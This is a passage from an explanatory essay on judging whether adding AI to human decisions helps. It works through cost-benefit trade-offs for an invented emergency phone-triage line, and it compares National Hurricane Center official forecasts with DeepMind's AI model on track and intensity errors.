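Whether the AI does more good than harm depends on how many false alarms the authority considers as bad as one miss. The net gain is zero at about 102. An authority that chose 150 would send an ambulance whenever the chance of an emergency exceeded 0.7%, while one that chose 80 would send one only if it exceeded 1.2%. Few people could say with confidence which of these they prefer, yet the two choices lead to opposite decisions about whether to use the AI.

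An analyst can easily count a harm twice in such an account. If the authority already considered delayed ambulances when it set its exchange rate, the false alarms entry includes crowding, and the analyst should remove the separate crowding entry. At an exchange rate of 100, counting crowding twice turns a net gain of about 0.85 into a net loss of about 0.15. Similarly, if the accuracy figures come from a period that included a faulty update, the analyst should not subtract the harm from that update again.

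### How large an unknown would have to be

Break-even analysis calculates how large an entry would have to be to change the conclusion. Circular A-4, the US guidance on regulatory analysis, recommends it for effects that nobody can quantify.

At an exchange rate of 150, the gain would be cancelled if crowding were about four times as harmful as assumed, or if faulty updates happened about six times a year instead of once in ten years. Lost skill could not cancel the gain while the AI is off for only 2% of calls, because those calls include just two emergencies, but it could if the AI were off about a quarter of the time.

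The account also omits the harm from the AI wrongly reassuring callers. About 7,800 callers would hear that their problem is not urgent, and some might wait too long to call back if they got worse. Staff reassure people too, so only the harm beyond what staff would cause counts. If that additional harm equalled one miss for every 2,500 of these callers, it would cancel the gain. An authority that can't measure this harm should still list it with that figure, so that doctors can judge whether the figure is plausible. Each threshold assumes that only one entry changes, but smaller changes in several entries could together cancel the gain.

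The accuracy figures are also uncertain. At this exchange rate, the AI has to avoid at least seven misses per 10,000 calls to be worth having. If the authority had tested each system on 100 separate emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for the ten misses avoided would run from about zero to 20. The authority would need to test each system on about 1,000 emergencies to rule out fewer than seven misses avoided.

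### The risk protection frontier

The phone line could change the AI's threshold, but reducing false alarms this way would increase misses. Graham and Wiener draw this kind of trade-off as a curve called the risk protection frontier. One axis measures protection against the target risk, and the other measures protection against the countervailing risk. The curve shows the best combinations that society can achieve with its present technology and resources, so from any point on it, society can improve one kind of protection only by giving up some of the other.

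Wiener illustrates the curve with airbags. Weakening the airbags of the 1990s would have been a move along the curve, because weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults. The "smart" airbag, a risk-superior option, would lie on a new curve further out. An organisation can also be inside the curve through inefficiency. For example, the Baltimore County schools could have spared four students an armed confrontation, without missing any guns, by making sure the principal saw that the alert had been cancelled.

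Wiener's main example of moving the curve outward is surgery. Infection killed between 25% and 60% of civilians who had amputations in Britain in the mid-1800s. Joseph Lister reported that the death rate from infection in one hospital fell from 45% to 15% after he introduced antiseptics. But antiseptics damaged the patient's tissue, and surgeons later turned to sterilising their instruments with heat. Such cases lead Wiener to caution that a risk-superior option costs money to develop and will eventually bring its own trade-offs.

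### Letting the AI raise urgency but never lower it

Suppose the phone line's staff rate every call first, and the AI can then raise the rating but not lower it. This rule would achieve little by itself. If the staff and the AI made their mistakes independently, the line would avoid 18 misses but add 1,782 false alarms, which is still 99 for each miss avoided.

The rule helps because it lets the line set a stricter threshold for the AI without losing any emergency that staff have caught. Assume that at the stricter threshold, the AI catches 12 of the 20 emergencies that staff miss and adds 400 false alarms. This is plausible for software with the original error rates, but only a test could confirm it. The other assumptions are:

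- The AI is still off for 2% of calls.
- Crowding falls in proportion to the false alarms, from 1 to 0.4.
- Lost skill still costs 0.2, although staff who rate every call themselves may keep more of their skill.
- A faulty update still costs 0.05. If it rated every call as mild, the staff's ratings would stand, but if it rated every call as urgent, it would overwhelm the ambulances.
- Callers get no faster answer, because staff still handle every call in full.

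| Entry | If 150 false alarms equal one miss | If 80 false alarms equal one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses avoided | +11.8 | +11.8 |
| Extra false alarms | −2.6 | −4.9 |
| Crowding that harms other patients | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Lost skill when the AI is off | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Faulty update | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Faster answering | 0 | 0 |
| Net gain | about 8.5 | about 6.2 |

When the AI is on, the new design leaves eight misses instead of ten and raises 1,390 false alarms instead of 1,980, so it is risk-superior to the first design. It is better than the present staff if one miss is at least as bad as about 35 false alarms. People who disagree about whether one miss is as bad as 80 false alarms or 150 can therefore agree on this design.

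The biggest threat to the result is that staff might take less care because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes. If the AI still caught 60% of what they missed, their misses would have to rise from 20 to about 42 before the gain disappeared at an exchange rate of 150. The design also saves no staff time, so it does not help a manager who wants the software to reduce the number of staff.

Penda Health's AI Consult is a partial precedent. It leaves every decision to the clinician, but some of its warnings lead clinicians to do less, for example by dropping an unnecessary antibiotic. Korom and colleagues found no patient safety report in which its advice had actively caused harm, though these reports include only harm that someone noticed.

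Penda's experience also shows that how and when the tool gives advice matters. Clinicians had to press a button to consult the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit and interrupts only for serious problems. In early tests it raised too many alerts about incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda also found that alerts were less useful once the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, because changing it was then awkward. On a phone line, the AI would have to raise the urgency before the caller hung up.

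### Testing the design before and during use

A phone line can use a silent trial to check the key assumption, that the AI catches 12 of the 20 emergencies staff miss, without exposing any caller to the AI's mistakes. *STEP* (2026) defines a silent trial as one in which a fixed version of the software runs on live cases while clinicians can't see its output. The phone line could then follow up with the callers to find the emergencies staff missed, and check which of them the software had flagged.

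Silent trials are becoming common in medicine. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidelines for them, would like them to be mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. One NHS team first ran software for prioritising chest X-rays without showing clinicians its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the results helped the team choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case.

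However, a silent trial can provide only part of the evidence for the comparison. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can't directly show whether software reduces workload or reporting time, because nobody is acting on the output. For the phone line, a silent trial would measure misses and false alarms but not crowding, lost skill or carelessness.

Those entries require a staged introduction, in which some staff use the AI and others don't. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends more caution for riskier changes. A blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored rollout may be enough for a small change, but a broad change that is hard to reverse needs a study in the real workflow. In either case, the organisation should decide in advance what results would make it withdraw the change. The paper describes a prompt that cut unsafe overconfidence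 by 24.7 percentage points, as scored by an AI judge, but also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that tracked only overconfidence would have considered the prompt an improvement.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends detecting lost skill by measuring how well people perform without AI after they have used it for some time. Regular work without AI would provide that measurement and might also preserve the skill. But in the redesigned example, switching the AI off for another 2% of calls would give up about 0.2 of the gain, as much as lost skill takes away in total. Practising on recorded calls would be better because it puts no caller at risk. The redesign also makes skill easier to track, since staff rate every call before they see the AI's opinion.

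A rehearsed fallback is a procedure that staff have practised for working without the AI when it fails. If they could switch to it within an hour of a faulty update, instead of after two days, the first design would lead to about one extra miss instead of 50. This estimate is a calculation that hasn't been tested in a trial, and it assumes that somebody notices the fault at once. In AISI's July 2026 incident, detection alone took about three days.

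### Adding AI to hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is a well-documented case of adding AI to human judgement and other models. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts a storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead, and issues a new forecast every six hours. Its specialists use many computer models, most of which solve the equations of physics, and consensus aids that combine several models. One aid, HCCA, gives more weight to models with a good record and corrects their known biases.

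The NHC introduced AI in stages. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models on the 2023 season. The models matched the best existing ones at predicting a storm's path, but they predicted its strength worse than a forecast based only on how past storms behaved. For 2025, NHC director Michael Brennan said in FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool* that AI would stay out of the official consensus while staff tested other blends separately. The trial was not fully silent, because forecasters began using AI models in late June. In 2026 the NHC added a Google DeepMind model to some of its consensus aids, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

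The NHC publishes its own errors beside those of the models for the same set of forecasts. The table gives average errors for 2025 from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). HCCA did not yet include DeepMind's model.

| Forecast | Official | DeepMind | HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, 2 days ahead (nautical miles) | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Atlantic position, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 |
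| Eastern Pacific position, 2 days ahead | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| Eastern Pacific position, 5 days ahead | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed, 2 days ahead (knots) | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Atlantic wind speed, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 2 days ahead | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 5 days ahead | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

DeepMind's model beat the official forecast on position in three of the four comparisons, but on wind speed in only one. The five-day figures are less certain because they come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many for the same storms. Even so, they don't support the claim in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model.

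The size of the gain depends on the baseline here too. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its model as giving forecasters an extra day, since its three-day forecasts are as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The gain over official forecasts in 2025 was smaller. DeepMind's three-day forecasts of position were about as accurate as official forecasts made nine hours later in the Atlantic and 15 hours later in the eastern Pacific.

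The gap in predicting position widened in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September, DeepMind's five-day position errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. HCCA was the best at predicting wind speed. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle. The NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better.

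Forecasters also can't trust a model simply because it uses AI. Local 10's hurricane specialist, Michael Lowry, says the European weather centre's AI model was "absolutely atrocious" at predicting storm strength in 2025. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026.

On these figures, human judgement did not improve on the best AI model's average error in position, and may have made it worse. But average error doesn't capture the risk from a model whose forecast jumps from one run to the next, when officials who order an evacuation can't easily reverse it six hours later. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecast shifted erratically. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.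 Forecasters also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. An algorithm doesn't do that, the NHC's Dan Brown told the news agency AFP, in an article republished by eNCA.

Blending forecasts can help because different models make different mistakes. If two forecasts have equally large but independent errors, the typical error of their average is about 29% smaller. But if one forecast's typical error is 1.5 times the other's, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a plain average is about 9% worse than the better forecast alone. As AI models improve, the NHC will therefore need to keep adjusting each model's weight, separately for position and wind speed.

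The NHC can make these adjustments because it finds out within days where every storm went. A phone line rarely learns what happened to a caller it told to stay at home. In the invented example, following up 1,000 callers whom staff had rated as non-urgent would uncover only about two missed emergencies. To measure its misses, the line would probably have to match its call records with hospital records. It would have to start before introducing the AI so that it had a baseline.
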